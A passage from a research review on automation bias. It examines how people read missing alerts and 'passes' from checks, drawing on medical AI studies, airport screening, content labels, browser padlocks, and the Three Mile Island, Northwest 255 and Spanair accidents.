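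Another limitation of the design is that the four cancers were easy to spot, whereas an actual AI program would be more likely to miss hard ones. If a radiologist would have missed a cancer anyway, a wrong "Normal" does no further harm. The jump from 2.7% to 33.0% therefore shows how much a false all-clear can affect detection of a visible hazard, and a real program's misses could well add less harm.

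### Alerts that never appeared

Electronic prescribing is a purer case of silence, because the software normally shows nothing when it finds no problem. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. For each of nine patient scenarios, students entered a list of medicines into a simulated prescribing system. In every scenario, one medicine was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

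The software alerted the student to the dangerous medicine in three scenarios and failed to do so in another three. The remaining three had no software check. The researchers rotated the scenarios among the conditions, so difficulty can't explain the results. Students missed 49.1% of the dangerous prescriptions with no check, 8.3% with a correct alert, and 77.8% when the software failed to alert them. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines did not significantly change this pattern.

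The students had easy access to a standard drug reference, and the researchers had told them always to double-check because the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong. A later analysis of the same experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), uses the system's log of what they looked up. Significantly fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine when the software failed to alert than when there was no software check. Among those who opened it, 46% missed the error when the software failed to alert, compared with 35% when there was no check. The software seems to have reduced both how often students looked up the medicine and how much doing so helped them, although those who looked it up may have differed from those who didn't.

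This is the largest of the experiments, and each student served as their own comparison. Its main weakness is that in every scenario where the software missed the dangerous medicine, it also gave a false alert about a safe one. A student who saw that alert may have concluded that the software had found the problem and stopped searching. The 77.8% therefore measures how students responded to a missing alert combined with a false one. The instructions also differed slightly between conditions, since in the scenarios without a check the researchers specifically advised students to use the drug reference to find errors.

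The results also may not carry over to practising doctors. Most of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and very few had any training in electronic prescribing. An experienced doctor may recognise a dangerous combination without looking it up, and so would need an alert less.

### Recent studies with real AI systems

Most reader studies of medical AI measure whether the AI helps overall, and they report little or nothing about how readers did on the cases it missed. The results published in 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

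*Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* reports that readers using AI recorded none of the lesions that the AI had failed to flag. The AI drew boxes around possible lesions in the long videos taken by a camera that the patient swallows. But these readers missed only 18 of 1,550 lesions, compared with 211 in conventional reading, so there were very few unflagged lesions for them to find.

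Other readers did overrule the AI when it missed something. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* concerns children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones break easily. It reports 52 instances in which the AI missed a fracture and at least five radiologists correctly disagreed with it. Evidently the radiologists didn't routinely defer to a clean result. But the count leaves out the misses that most of them accepted, so it doesn't give the rate at which they caught the AI's errors.

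*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists' decisions as second readers when the first reader was an AI and when it was another radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if it came from the AI. This counts against the idea that experts defer to machines more than to people. It doesn't show that an AI's all-clear is harmless, because every second reader saw a first opinion, and the wrong opinions included false alarms as well as missed cancers. The AI was more prone to false alarms than the human first readers, and final accuracy was lower when it went first (80.8%, against 85.0%).

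None of these studies was designed to test whether a real AI's misses leave readers worse off than they would have been alone, and none shows that they do. The controlled experiments indicate that added misses are likely wherever people can detect the hazard by themselves, and the recent studies suggest that the effect varies a good deal with the task and the readers.

### Added misses against average benefits

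An aid that causes some misses can still prevent many more. In Skitka's first study, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.7. The aided group gained about 11 correct responses when the aid announced events correctly, but lost about two when it stayed silent and four when it gave wrong instructions. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers found 88.5% of abnormalities with AI and 54.2% without, and every reader improved. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis, also finds that readers detect more lung nodules in CT scans with AI on average, although the studies are few and their results vary considerably.

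If students respond as they did in the prescribing experiment, they will miss 8.3% of the dangerous prescriptions that the software flags and 77.8% of those it doesn't, compared with 49.1% when they work without it. The software therefore reduces the total missed only if it flags more than about 41% of dangerous prescriptions. If it flags 90%, students will miss about 15% of all dangerous prescriptions.

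People might rely more heavily on better software, and Lyell and colleagues note that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. That would not change the conclusion much, because even if students missed every error the software failed to flag, they would do as well with the software as without it once it detected about 56% of errors. The added misses are therefore rarely a reason to give up a check that catches most of what it covers, though they are a reason to use it carefully.

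This arithmetic treats all misses as equally bad. A check that catches trivial errors well but lethal ones poorly could reduce the number of misses and still increase the harm.

How often the machine fails also matters, and experimenters usually have to make it fail much more often than a useful check would. The software missed two-thirds of the cancers in Alberdi and colleagues' set, and the prescribing aid failed in half of the scenarios where it was switched on. The number of added misses in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how many to expect in practice. The effect on each hazard the machine misses is more informative, but it could also differ from practice. People who see an aid fail repeatedly may watch it more closely than they would at work, where it might fail once a month, and this would make the effect smaller. The effect could be larger when experimenters conceal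 that an aid has become less reliable, because people's trust in it was reasonable until then.

The added misses matter most to an organisation that counts on its staff to catch what the software lets through. A hospital that went by the students' unaided results might expect them to catch about half of the dangerous prescriptions that the software missed, but in the experiment they caught 22%. If the software detected 90% of dangerous prescriptions, the hospital would expect about 5% to get past both the software and the students, but the true figure would be nearly 8%. Testing people without the software can't show this difference. The hospital would have to plant errors that the software is known to miss and count how many the staff catch with the software running.

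## Do people extend a pass to hazards the check does not cover?

The prescribing experiment suggests that people can be misled when a check doesn't flag a hazard it covers. Researchers have done much less work on whether a pass also makes people less alert to hazards the check doesn't cover. The most direct test found no such effect, and most of the evidence for one concerns people's beliefs rather than their behavior.

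A direct test needs people responsible for two hazards, only one of which the check covers. The check must give no information about the other, and a comparison group must do the same job without the check. The researchers should also record how often people miss the uncovered hazard, because someone who wrongly says a check covers everything may still look for hazards themselves. Nearly all the studies lack at least one of these features.

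### Guns and knives beside an explosives detector

Airport screening is the closest case, because the software used at some airports checks for only one of the hazards that screeners look for. Screeners search X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives and bombs, and the software draws a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. It doesn't look for guns or knives, so a bag without a frame could contain either. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre on airport security, advises screeners to inspect the images for guns and knives however their airport uses the software.

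In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) analysed the decisions of 98 professional screeners in a simulated version of this job. Each screener judged 384 images, 48 of which contained a bomb, gun or knife built into an electronic device, such as a notebook computer or a kettle. One group worked without the software and saw the devices in separate trays. A second group saw the same trays with the software switched on, and a third had the software but saw the devices inside packed bags. The software framed 12 of the 16 bombs and never framed an image with a gun or a knife.

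For the trays, the software increased the share of bombs that screeners found. Huegli and colleagues had predicted that it wouldn't affect how well screeners found guns and knives, and it didn't. They concluded that the software doesn't impair screeners' attention to other prohibited items.

This is the only study here that meets all the requirements for a direct test, so it deserves the most weight. However, it couldn't have detected a small effect. Screeners found guns very well in every condition, so any difference between conditions would have been hard to see. Knives were a better test, but each screener saw only 16 of them, and each group had only about 33 screeners.

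The group with the software also stopped nearly twice as many harmless trays as the group without it. People who are readier to stop a tray should catch more knives, which could have hidden a small loss of attention. But the extra stops also suggest that the screeners weren't treating unframed trays as cleared. They stopped about 9% of the harmless trays without a frame, which appears to be more than the unaided group's rate for all harmless trays.

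The result may not apply to people who know less about their tools, such as a manager who sees a green mark from an unfamiliar test. Professional screeners have to find guns and knives every day, and they probably know what the red frames are for. They also don't defer to the software much. CASRA reports that in an earlier experiment with a similar aid, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms for bare explosives (explosive material without the wires and detonator of a finished bomb).

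The same screeners did miss many bombs that the software should have framed but didn't, including 60% of those in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the software. They may be right, but the unaided group missed roughly half of all the bombs or more, and the few unframed bombs may have been harder than average to detect. The high miss rates therefore don't establish that people read too much into a missing frame for hazards the software covers but interpret it correctly for hazards it doesn't cover.

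### When the alarm is in the wrong place

*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) later examined what happens when the software wrongly frames something in a bag that contains a gun or a knife. The analysis covered 99 professional screeners, who each judged 534 images, including 64 with bombs, 32 with guns and 32 with knives. For every screener, the software correctly framed 48 of the bombs and wrongly framed something harmless in 32 other images. The three groups of screeners differed only in where the wrong frames appeared.

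| Group | Wrong frames on bags with nothing prohibited | Wrong frames on bags with a gun | Wrong frames on bags with a knife |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Misplaced alarms only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both kinds | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Screeners in the two groups with misplaced alarms found significantly fewer knives than those in the group with false alarms only, a difference Huegli and colleagues put at about 8 percentage points. The group with both kinds of wrong alarm also found significantly fewer guns. All three groups found about the same share of bombs, 90% to 93%.

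The software's errors about explosives therefore seem to have made screeners worse at finding something the software doesn't cover. Huegli and colleagues call this a spill-over effect and suggest that a misplaced alarm may cause people to stop searching. A screener may look at the framed object, decide it is harmless and approve the bag without searching the rest. The researchers had warned the screeners that an alarm could be wrong while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag, but this evidently didn't prevent the effect.

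This is only indirect evidence about passes, because an alarm distracted the screeners. The group that got only false alarms is more relevant to passes, since the software flagged none of the guns and knives these screeners were shown. They found the most knives, but the experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether they would have found even more without the software.

The results for the group with both kinds of wrong alarm are harder to explain. If a misplaced frame affects only the bag it appears on, this group should have lost about half as much as the group with misplaced alarms only, because half as many of its knives were in wrongly framed bags. Instead, it did at least as badly. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only misplaced alarms could adapt, since a frame with no bomb in it always meant a gun or a knife elsewhere. With two kinds of error, a wrong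 frame was less informative. This explanation is plausible, but the groups were small enough that chance could also explain the result.

### Unmarked areas of a medical image

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, supplemented the statistics from the mammography trial with about a month of observation. They watched readers in the trial and in everyday screening, filmed them and asked them to think aloud.

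The software's designers intended the marks only to draw attention to an area, but readers sometimes also used them to decide whether the area was suspicious. One said that without the mark she would probably have let a case go, but that she would now probably recall the woman for further tests. Other readers used the absence of a mark as evidence against a recall.

Readers therefore sometimes treated an unmarked area as cleared. The observations don't show how often, but they fit the earlier finding that missing marks reassured readers who were unsure about a normal case. In the trial, the rate at which readers wrongly recalled healthy women with unmarked mammograms was 6 percentage points lower with the software. This was the only type of case for which their error rate changed significantly.

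The software was meant to help these readers notice things they might have overlooked, but they used it to judge whether things they had already noticed were harmless. They extended the pass to a different question about cancer, which the software does cover, rather than to another hazard. Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence that missing marks made readers look less carefully, though they couldn't rule it out.

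This use of the software wasn't always a mistake, since the unmarked cases in the trial were usually normal. Alberdi and colleagues say that asking readers to ignore missing marks entirely might be wrong as well as psychologically impossible. The danger is that the published detection rate measures how well the software finds cancers, not how often an unmarked feature that looks doubtful to a person turns out to be cancer.

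With experience, the readers also came to expect the software to mark some features and not others, and they took this into account when interpreting its marks. This suggests that they did not take the absence of a mark as clearance for everything. However, their expectations came from watching the software and may not have been accurate.

Chest X-ray software is better for testing uncovered hazards because it usually looks for a short list of findings. López Alcolea, Fernández Alfonso and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, examined a product that looks for five findings: nodules, opacities, fluid around the lungs, collapsed lungs and fractures. They compared its results with a senior radiologist's reading of X-rays from 784 emergency patients at a hospital in Madrid.

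The senior radiologist found abnormalities in the middle of the chest, mostly enlarged hearts, in 16% of the patients. The software doesn't look for these, yet they were more common than any of the five findings it does look for, the most common of which was opacities, at 14%. Another 20% of patients had other lung findings it doesn't look for. The software also lists the findings it has not detected, so a doctor can see several negative results beside an X-ray that shows an enlarged heart.

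That is a large gap in coverage, but the study doesn't show whether doctors overlook it. The radiologists who read the X-rays didn't see the software's results, so the absence of a flag couldn't have influenced them. To test whether radiologists take an all-clear to cover more than the software checks, researchers would have to ask them to report everything they see, with and without the software's results, and compare how often they miss the enlarged hearts.

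Huegli and colleagues cite eye-tracking research which found that people using aids that mark areas of an image mainly inspect those areas. A radiologist using such an aid might therefore pay less attention to an abnormality elsewhere, whether or not the software is designed to detect it. This could happen even if the radiologist knew exactly what the software covered, because the marks could still influence where they looked.

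### What people infer from a missing label

Studies of labels on news and images are much larger. Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people post online, so most false stories carry no warning. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested whether putting warnings on some false headlines makes the others seem more accurate. The gap in coverage here exists because nobody has checked the other headlines, although fact-checking can detect false ones.

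In the first study, 5,271 Americans judged 24 headlines, half of them true and half false. A control group saw no warnings. The other participants saw the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. They rated the headlines with warnings as somewhat less accurate than the control group did, and the headlines without warnings as somewhat more accurate.

In the second study, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and the warning was plainer, just the word "FALSE". A third group also saw "TRUE" on some of the true headlines, which made it clear that nobody had checked the unlabeled ones. MIT's news office reported the rates for false headlines in 2020.

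| Labels shown | Would consider sharing false headlines labelled "FALSE" | Would consider sharing false headlines with no label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" on some, and "TRUE" on some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

People were about 6 points more willing to share an unlabelled false headline when other headlines had warnings. The increase disappeared when true headlines had labels too. This supports the idea that people took a missing warning to mean that someone had checked the headline and found it true. When Pennycook and colleagues asked participants directly, a substantial share of those who had seen only warnings believed that fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines.

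These people were clearly wrong about what had been checked, but it is less clear that participants in general gave the missing warning too much weight. Pennycook and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that even an ideal reasoner should find a headline more credible when it has no warning, provided that some false headlines get one. In their first study, 12 of the 18 headlines without a warning were true, or 67%, compared with 50% of the headlines shown to the control group. Some increase in confidence in the headlines without a warning was therefore justified, and the study doesn't show that participants' confidence rose too much.

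The same reaction would be much harder to justify online. Suppose half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers put warnings on 5% of the false ones. A headline with no warning then has a 51% chance of being true. A reader who thinks fact-checkers catch half of the false ones will put the chance at 67%. This is the same mistake as overestimating a check's coverage when calculating the chance of a hazard after a pass. The experiment shows that people draw a conclusion from the absence of a warning. Whether they read too much into it depends on how much checking they think was done.

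Researchers have since found similar effects with labels on AI-generated images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people in total evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI-generated images had labels, people were more likely to think the unlabelled content was authentic. The labels are about authenticity, so this result again concerns items the labelling had missed.

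A label on an image can also affect whether people believe the claim that appears with it. An "AI-generated" label describes how the image was made but doesn't show whether the claim is true, since people can use a real photograph to illustrate a lie or an AI-generated picture to illustrate a fact. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), which combined focus groups with a survey of more than 1,300 people in the US and the EU, tested belief in the claims themselves. According to a summary by CISPA, a German research centre for information security, labels made people more likely to trust false content that had no label and to doubt true content that did.

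This is the best evidence from the label studies that people extend a pass beyond its coverage. People seem to have treated a label about the image as a verdict on the claim too. The other study found the same confusion for labelled posts, since the labels reduced belief even when the claims were true. A missing label could still be weak evidence that a claim is true if people who spread false claims use AI-generated images more often than others do. But that would depend on how common such images are, which most readers probably don't know.

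This result may not apply to professional overseers, for two reasons. The participants were members of the public who saw a series of posts in a survey, and they faced no consequences for wrong answers. They also weren't responsible for finding false claims, whereas an airport screener is responsible for finding knives. Someone with that responsibility may be less inclined to treat a missing label as evidence about something the label doesn't cover.

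### Whether trust in one function spreads to others

If people judge a machine as a whole, a good record in one task should make them less careful about others. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust in each function reflects how well that function works, rather than the system as a whole. A screener whose trust has low functional specificity might be less careful about knives because the software is good at finding bombs.

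Experiments on this question mostly concern distrust. In the second part of *Trust in Automation*, Muir and Moray (1996) had people supervise a simulated industrial process. When one function of an automatic component was unreliable, people also trusted another function of the same component less, but their distrust didn't extend to a separate component in the same system. This suggests that trust spreads within what people see as a single device and not much further.

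Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, found that trust can spread from one automated aid to another. Their participants kept an aircraft on course in a simulated flight while watching several gauges, with aids that warned of problems. They behaved towards a perfectly reliable aid much as they did towards unreliable ones. This fits system-wide trust, in which people treat the aids alike, rather than component-specific trust, in which they would rely more on the perfect aid.

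The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Several similar aids on one screen may look like parts of one system, while two pieces of plant equipment may look separate. If so, a dashboard that shows the results of ten different tests as a row of identical green marks might encourage people to trust or distrust them together, even if the tests differ greatly in quality.

However, neither study tested whether a good aid increases trust where there is no aid at all, which is what over-reading a pass would require. Both mainly found that a bad function or aid reduced trust in a good one. System-wide trust suggests that over-reading could happen, since people who merge their impressions of a good aid and a bad one should trust the bad one too much. But bad impressions may spread more easily than good ones. Also, each function in these experiments had some automation of its own, whereas an uncovered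 hazard has none.

Researchers studying AI models have tested whether people who see success in one task expect it in another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people generalising from one answer to another. Participants learned whether a respondent had answered one question correctly, then judged how it would do on a different question. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks.

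The people in the study generalised in consistent ways, which a program could learn to predict. But AI models didn't follow the patterns people expected. A person who can solve a hard algebra problem can nearly always do simple arithmetic, but a model that solves the same problem may get the arithmetic wrong. Vafa and colleagues calculated how well various models would perform if people used them only on questions they expected the models to get right. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones, because people were confident enough to use them on questions that the models then got wrong.

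This is close to over-reading a pass, if the correct answer stands for the pass and the next question for the hazard it didn't cover. The study measured people's beliefs directly but calculated the harm from those beliefs, since no participant handed real work to a model and suffered from its mistakes. According to MIT's news office, people also changed their beliefs about a model more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one, so a single success may mislead them less than the headline result suggests.

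Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, investigated why these generalisations go wrong. In their experiments, people assumed that tasks that are difficult for humans are also difficult for AI. They therefore took success on a task that humans find hard as strong evidence of good overall performance, and failure on an easy task as strong evidence of poor performance. This assumption can lead people to trust an AI too much or too little. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, it made potential users lose confidence after seeing answers that were no less informative than others but looked less like the ones a person would give.

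This suggests that people are most likely to extend a pass too far when they reason about an AI model as they would about a person. Someone who learns that an applicant has passed a medical exam can reasonably assume that the applicant knows many things the exam didn't ask about, because those abilities usually go together in people. The same assumption about an AI model may be wrong.

### What people believe a pass covers

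Surveys show that many people misunderstand what familiar safety indicators cover. For years, web browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering what passes between the user and the site. It doesn't show that the site is honest, because a fraudster can encrypt a connection as easily as a bank can.

In *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), Google's Chrome team reported that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research understood the precise meaning of the padlock icon, and that nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) displayed it because they use encrypted connections. That September, Chrome replaced the padlock with an icon that looks like a pair of sliders, which suggests settings rather than safety.

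*"It builds trust with the customers"* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) describes a Google survey of 1,880 people. Many took the padlock as a sign of a site's general privacy, security or trustworthiness, which clearly extends a pass beyond what the check covers. But when participants had to judge whether a site was trustworthy, only 23% to 44% of them referred to the padlock. People can misunderstand the padlock without relying on it, so the other 89% may not all have trusted fraudulent sites because of it.

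People who noticed the padlock said its absence would put them off a hypothetical purchase. That was often sensible, since entering a card number over an unencrypted connection is risky. The survey shows that the misunderstanding was widespread, but not how many people lost money because of it.

Drivers have similar misconceptions about blind-spot monitors, which light up when a vehicle is beside the car and out of the driver's view. McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018) surveyed owners of recent cars for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, in *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Nearly 80% of those with a blind-spot monitor didn't know its limitations or were mistaken about them. Some thought it could monitor the road behind the car. Others thought it could reliably detect pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles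 passing at high speed.

That figure combines mistakes about coverage (the road behind) with mistakes about the detection rate (fast vehicles, if the monitor is designed to detect them but often misses them). It also includes people who didn't know the limitations, some of whom may have been cautious because they didn't know.

The survey also asked about looking, which is closer to behaviour than knowledge is. About a quarter of owners with a blind-spot monitor or a rear cross-traffic alert (which warns of vehicles approaching as the car reverses) said they felt comfortable relying on it alone, without checking over their shoulder. That is far fewer than the 80% with gaps in their knowledge, and feeling comfortable doesn't mean they fail to look. A study of police-reported crashes by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with blind-spot monitors had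 14% fewer lane-change crashes. Drivers' misunderstandings evidently don't cancel the monitors' benefit for the crashes they are meant to prevent. The study counted only lane-change crashes, so it can't show whether drivers have become less careful about cyclists or the road behind them.

People's stated trust can also be a poor guide to how they use a check. After the 2022 airport experiment, Huegli and colleagues asked the screeners who had worked with the software how much they trusted it. Their answers did not correlate significantly with how often they agreed with the software when it raised no alarm (the coefficient was 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). In Skitka's flight simulation, students who thought their aid missed about one event in five still failed to watch the gauges closely enough.

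For AI, the closest equivalent to the padlock is a certification label, which shows the public that an independent auditor has examined a product. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about such labels. In the survey, a label significantly increased trust in an AI system and willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes cases. People had a stronger preference for a label when the stakes were high.

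A genuine audit is a good reason to trust a product more, so an increase in trust doesn't show that people read too much into the label. To find out whether they did, the researchers would have had to compare the increase with what the audit covered. Interviewees thought that a label could ease their concerns about privacy and data protection but would do less to settle concerns about how well the AI performs. If that holds more widely, people may not automatically assume that an AI label covers everything that could go wrong. But both the interviews and the survey dealt with attitudes and hypothetical uses, so they can't show whether people who use a certified product check its answers less often.

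## What do accident investigations show about indicators read too broadly?

Surveys record what people believe about an indicator but seldom the harm that results from those beliefs. Accident investigators start with the harm and use recordings, wreckage and testimony to work out what each instrument was showing and how the people in charge responded. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light covered less than the operators thought. On two airliners, in 1987 and 2008, an alarm was not working when the pilots needed it, so they could infer nothing from its silence.

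### A valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island shut down. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

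The control room had an indicator light for this valve. The light correctly showed that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The light would have looked the same if the valve had stuck open, so it was no evidence of whether the valve had stuck.

Valves usually respond correctly to the control system, so the operators' first assumption was reasonable, but they kept to it for too long. The President's Commission found that they relied on the light and did not heed other indications. One clue was that pressure in the cooling system was falling while the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure. An engineer at another utility had analysed that combination more than a year earlier. Other clues were hard to find because more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, some key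 indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

Emergency pumps had started automatically, and the Commission concluded that they would have prevented the damage to the core even with the valve stuck open. But the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They were used to keeping the pressurizer at a set level, and they feared that the whole system was filling with water. In effect, they treated the level in one tank as a measure of the water in the whole system. This mistake probably did more harm than misreading the light, and it is closer to a commission error, because the operators were acting on a reading that seemed too high.

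The operators also missed some lights that were correct. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account on a campaign group's website, says that 14 seconds into the accident an operator noticed that the emergency feedwater pumps were running, but missed two lights showing that a closed valve blocked each line from the pumps. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The running pumps, like the signal to close, were only part of what the operators needed to know.

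Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising. But the plant was running at only 9% of full power, and operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes by closing a backup valve. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do. As a result, the operators at Three Mile Island had less reason to suspect a stuck valve than they should have had.

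### A silent alarm at Detroit

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit with retracted flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. It crashed after about 14 seconds in the air, killing 154 of the 155 people aboard and two on the ground. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, whose first item was the flaps.

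The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (also called the MD-82), had a take-off warning for exactly this mistake. It was designed to sound a horn and name the fault in a recorded voice if the pilots advanced the throttles with the flaps or slats in the wrong position. But the warning had no electrical power, so it could not detect the mistake.

The stall alarm, which sounded after take-off, helped investigators work out that the take-off warning had lost power. The alarm's voice normally plays through two channels slightly out of step, but the cockpit recording contained only one voice, and the missing channel shared a power supply with the take-off warning. Investigators traced the loss of power to a single circuit breaker, but couldn't establish whether someone had opened it, it had tripped, or a film on its contacts had blocked the current. The take-off warning had apparently been working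 about two hours earlier, when an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit heard it say "flaps, flaps" after a landing.

The warning system also had a light to indicate that it had failed, but the light monitored about 80% of the system's internal components and not the incoming power. When investigators opened the same breaker on a similar aircraft, the light did not come on. The manufacturer had stated in its failure analysis that the light would come on, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved that analysis when it certified the aircraft. Northwest's training manager testified that pilots would expect to be alerted if the warning system failed. This is the best evidence in the case that people read an indicator too broadly, and it concerns the people who built, approved and taught the system at least as much as the two pilots.

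The NTSB found no indication that the pilots failed to set the flaps because they were relying on the warning. They seem to have forgotten. After a change of runway, the first officer consulted his performance charts at about the time he would normally have extended the flaps. The captain then missed a turn, and by the time the aircraft had passed the place where crews usually finished the checklist, both men probably thought they had completed it.

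Other pilots did use the silence as a check. Northwest crews testified that some of them briefly advanced a throttle while taxiing and, if no alarm sounded, assumed the aircraft was ready for take-off. One of the airline's check pilots recommended this. Crews had a sensible reason to do it, since a slightly wrong trim setting could set off the alarm on the runway and force them to abandon the take-off. But a broken alarm stays silent even when the aircraft is set up wrongly, and the NTSB worried that crews who did this would believe they had tested the alarm too. To test it, they would have to advance the throttles with something deliberately set wrong and listen for the horn.

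A University of Miami professor who studied cockpit automation told the inquiry about a wider pattern that researchers called "primary backup inversion", in which pilots come to wait for an automatic alert that is supposed to back up their own watchfulness. For example, he said, pilots should make a call 1,000 feet before levelling off, but many made it only when the altitude alert sounded. The alert worked in his example, so his testimony makes it more plausible that the Detroit crew relied on an alert's silence, but doesn't show that they did.

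The NTSB thinks that when the throttles went forward and no horn sounded, the silence would have strengthened the pilots' belief that the flaps were set. Seconds later the stall warnings began, and the NTSB thinks the pilots blamed windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The windshear procedure leaves the flaps alone, whereas the procedure for a stall after take-off calls for extending them. This reconstruction is reasonable, but both pilots died and could not confirm it. Controllers had also been broadcasting windshear alerts, so the pilots might have blamed the wind even if they had never thought about the take-off warning.

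The crew had other evidence of the mistake. The flap indicator read zero, two lights that should have been on were off, and the automatic throttle wouldn't engage at first. The flap and slat displays were at the edge of the area pilots normally watch during take-off, or outside it. The circuit breakers were behind the captain's seat, and the recording shows that the crew spent about two seconds checking them before starting the engines. Even a careful look would have missed a breaker that tripped later or one that looked closed but passed no current.

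The manufacturer offered a different explanation. In 1989 it asked the NTSB to reopen the case because the same pilots might have disconnected a similar alarm on another aircraft two days before the crash (*The Nation*, Los Angeles Times news summary, 1989). If they did so again at Detroit, they were unlikely to be relying on the alarm's silence, unless they had forgotten disconnecting it. The manufacturer had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the NTSB had already said it couldn't rule out a deliberate disconnection.

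Before the accident, Northwest crews tested the warning when they took over an aircraft. This crew had last done so three flights earlier, if at all. Two weeks after the crash, McDonnell Douglas recommended a test before leaving the gate on every flight, and the NTSB reported that all operators of the type had adopted it. *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, says instead that the FAA required a test before each take-off. The new test narrowed the gap, but the NTSB pointed out that a pass at the gate doesn't cover a breaker that trips on the way to the runway. It recommended changing the fail light so that it would also show a loss of power.

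### The same alarm at Madrid

On 20 August 2008, Spanair flight 5022, also an MD-82, crashed on take-off from Madrid with 172 people aboard. Its flaps and slats were retracted, and again the take-off warning did not sound. Spain's air accident commission, CIAIAC, published the official investigation as *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011).

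The crew abandoned a take-off that afternoon and returned to the ramp to have an outside-air temperature probe fixed because it was reading too high, according to Lacagnina's (2012) summary for the Flight Safety Foundation. After an hour's delay, they taxied out again, skipped critical checklist items and didn't extend the flaps.

The hot probe may have been a sign that the take-off warning wasn't working. *Conclusiones Spanair Congreso 21 04 2021* (2021), a conference paper critical of how the case was handled, explains that one relay served both. The relay signals to aircraft systems whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air, and on this type it switches the take-off warning off in flight. If it had wrongly signalled "in the air", it could have heated the probe on the ground and switched off the warning. According to the paper, the mechanics stopped the heating by disconnecting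 a circuit but didn't look for the cause. If the relay was at fault, they removed the one visible symptom and left the warning disabled.

That explanation fits the facts, but CIAIAC officially concluded that the reason for the warning's failure "could not be reliably established", as quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database. CIAIAC analysed the relay three times between June 2009 and March 2011.

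The evidence also doesn't establish that these pilots relied on the warning's silence. CIAIAC lists two contributing factors, the missing warning and poor crew coordination. The crew did read too much into a different kind of pass, a spoken checklist answer. According to *Spanair Flight 5022*, an encyclopedia article based on the official reports, the co-pilot recited the correct flap and slat values during the final checks without looking at the actual settings. Such an answer comes from a person rather than an automated system, but it has the same weakness as the throttle test at Northwest, because it sounds the same whether or not anyone has checked anything.

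The Northwest crash had supposedly led every operator to test the alarm before each flight, but 21 years later a Spanair aircraft of the same type crashed without the alarm sounding. CIAIAC compared how various European airlines checked the alarm. It lists measures taken after the accident, including a European airworthiness directive, an FAA safety alert, and changes to the manufacturer's and Spanair's manuals.

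### What an accident file leaves out

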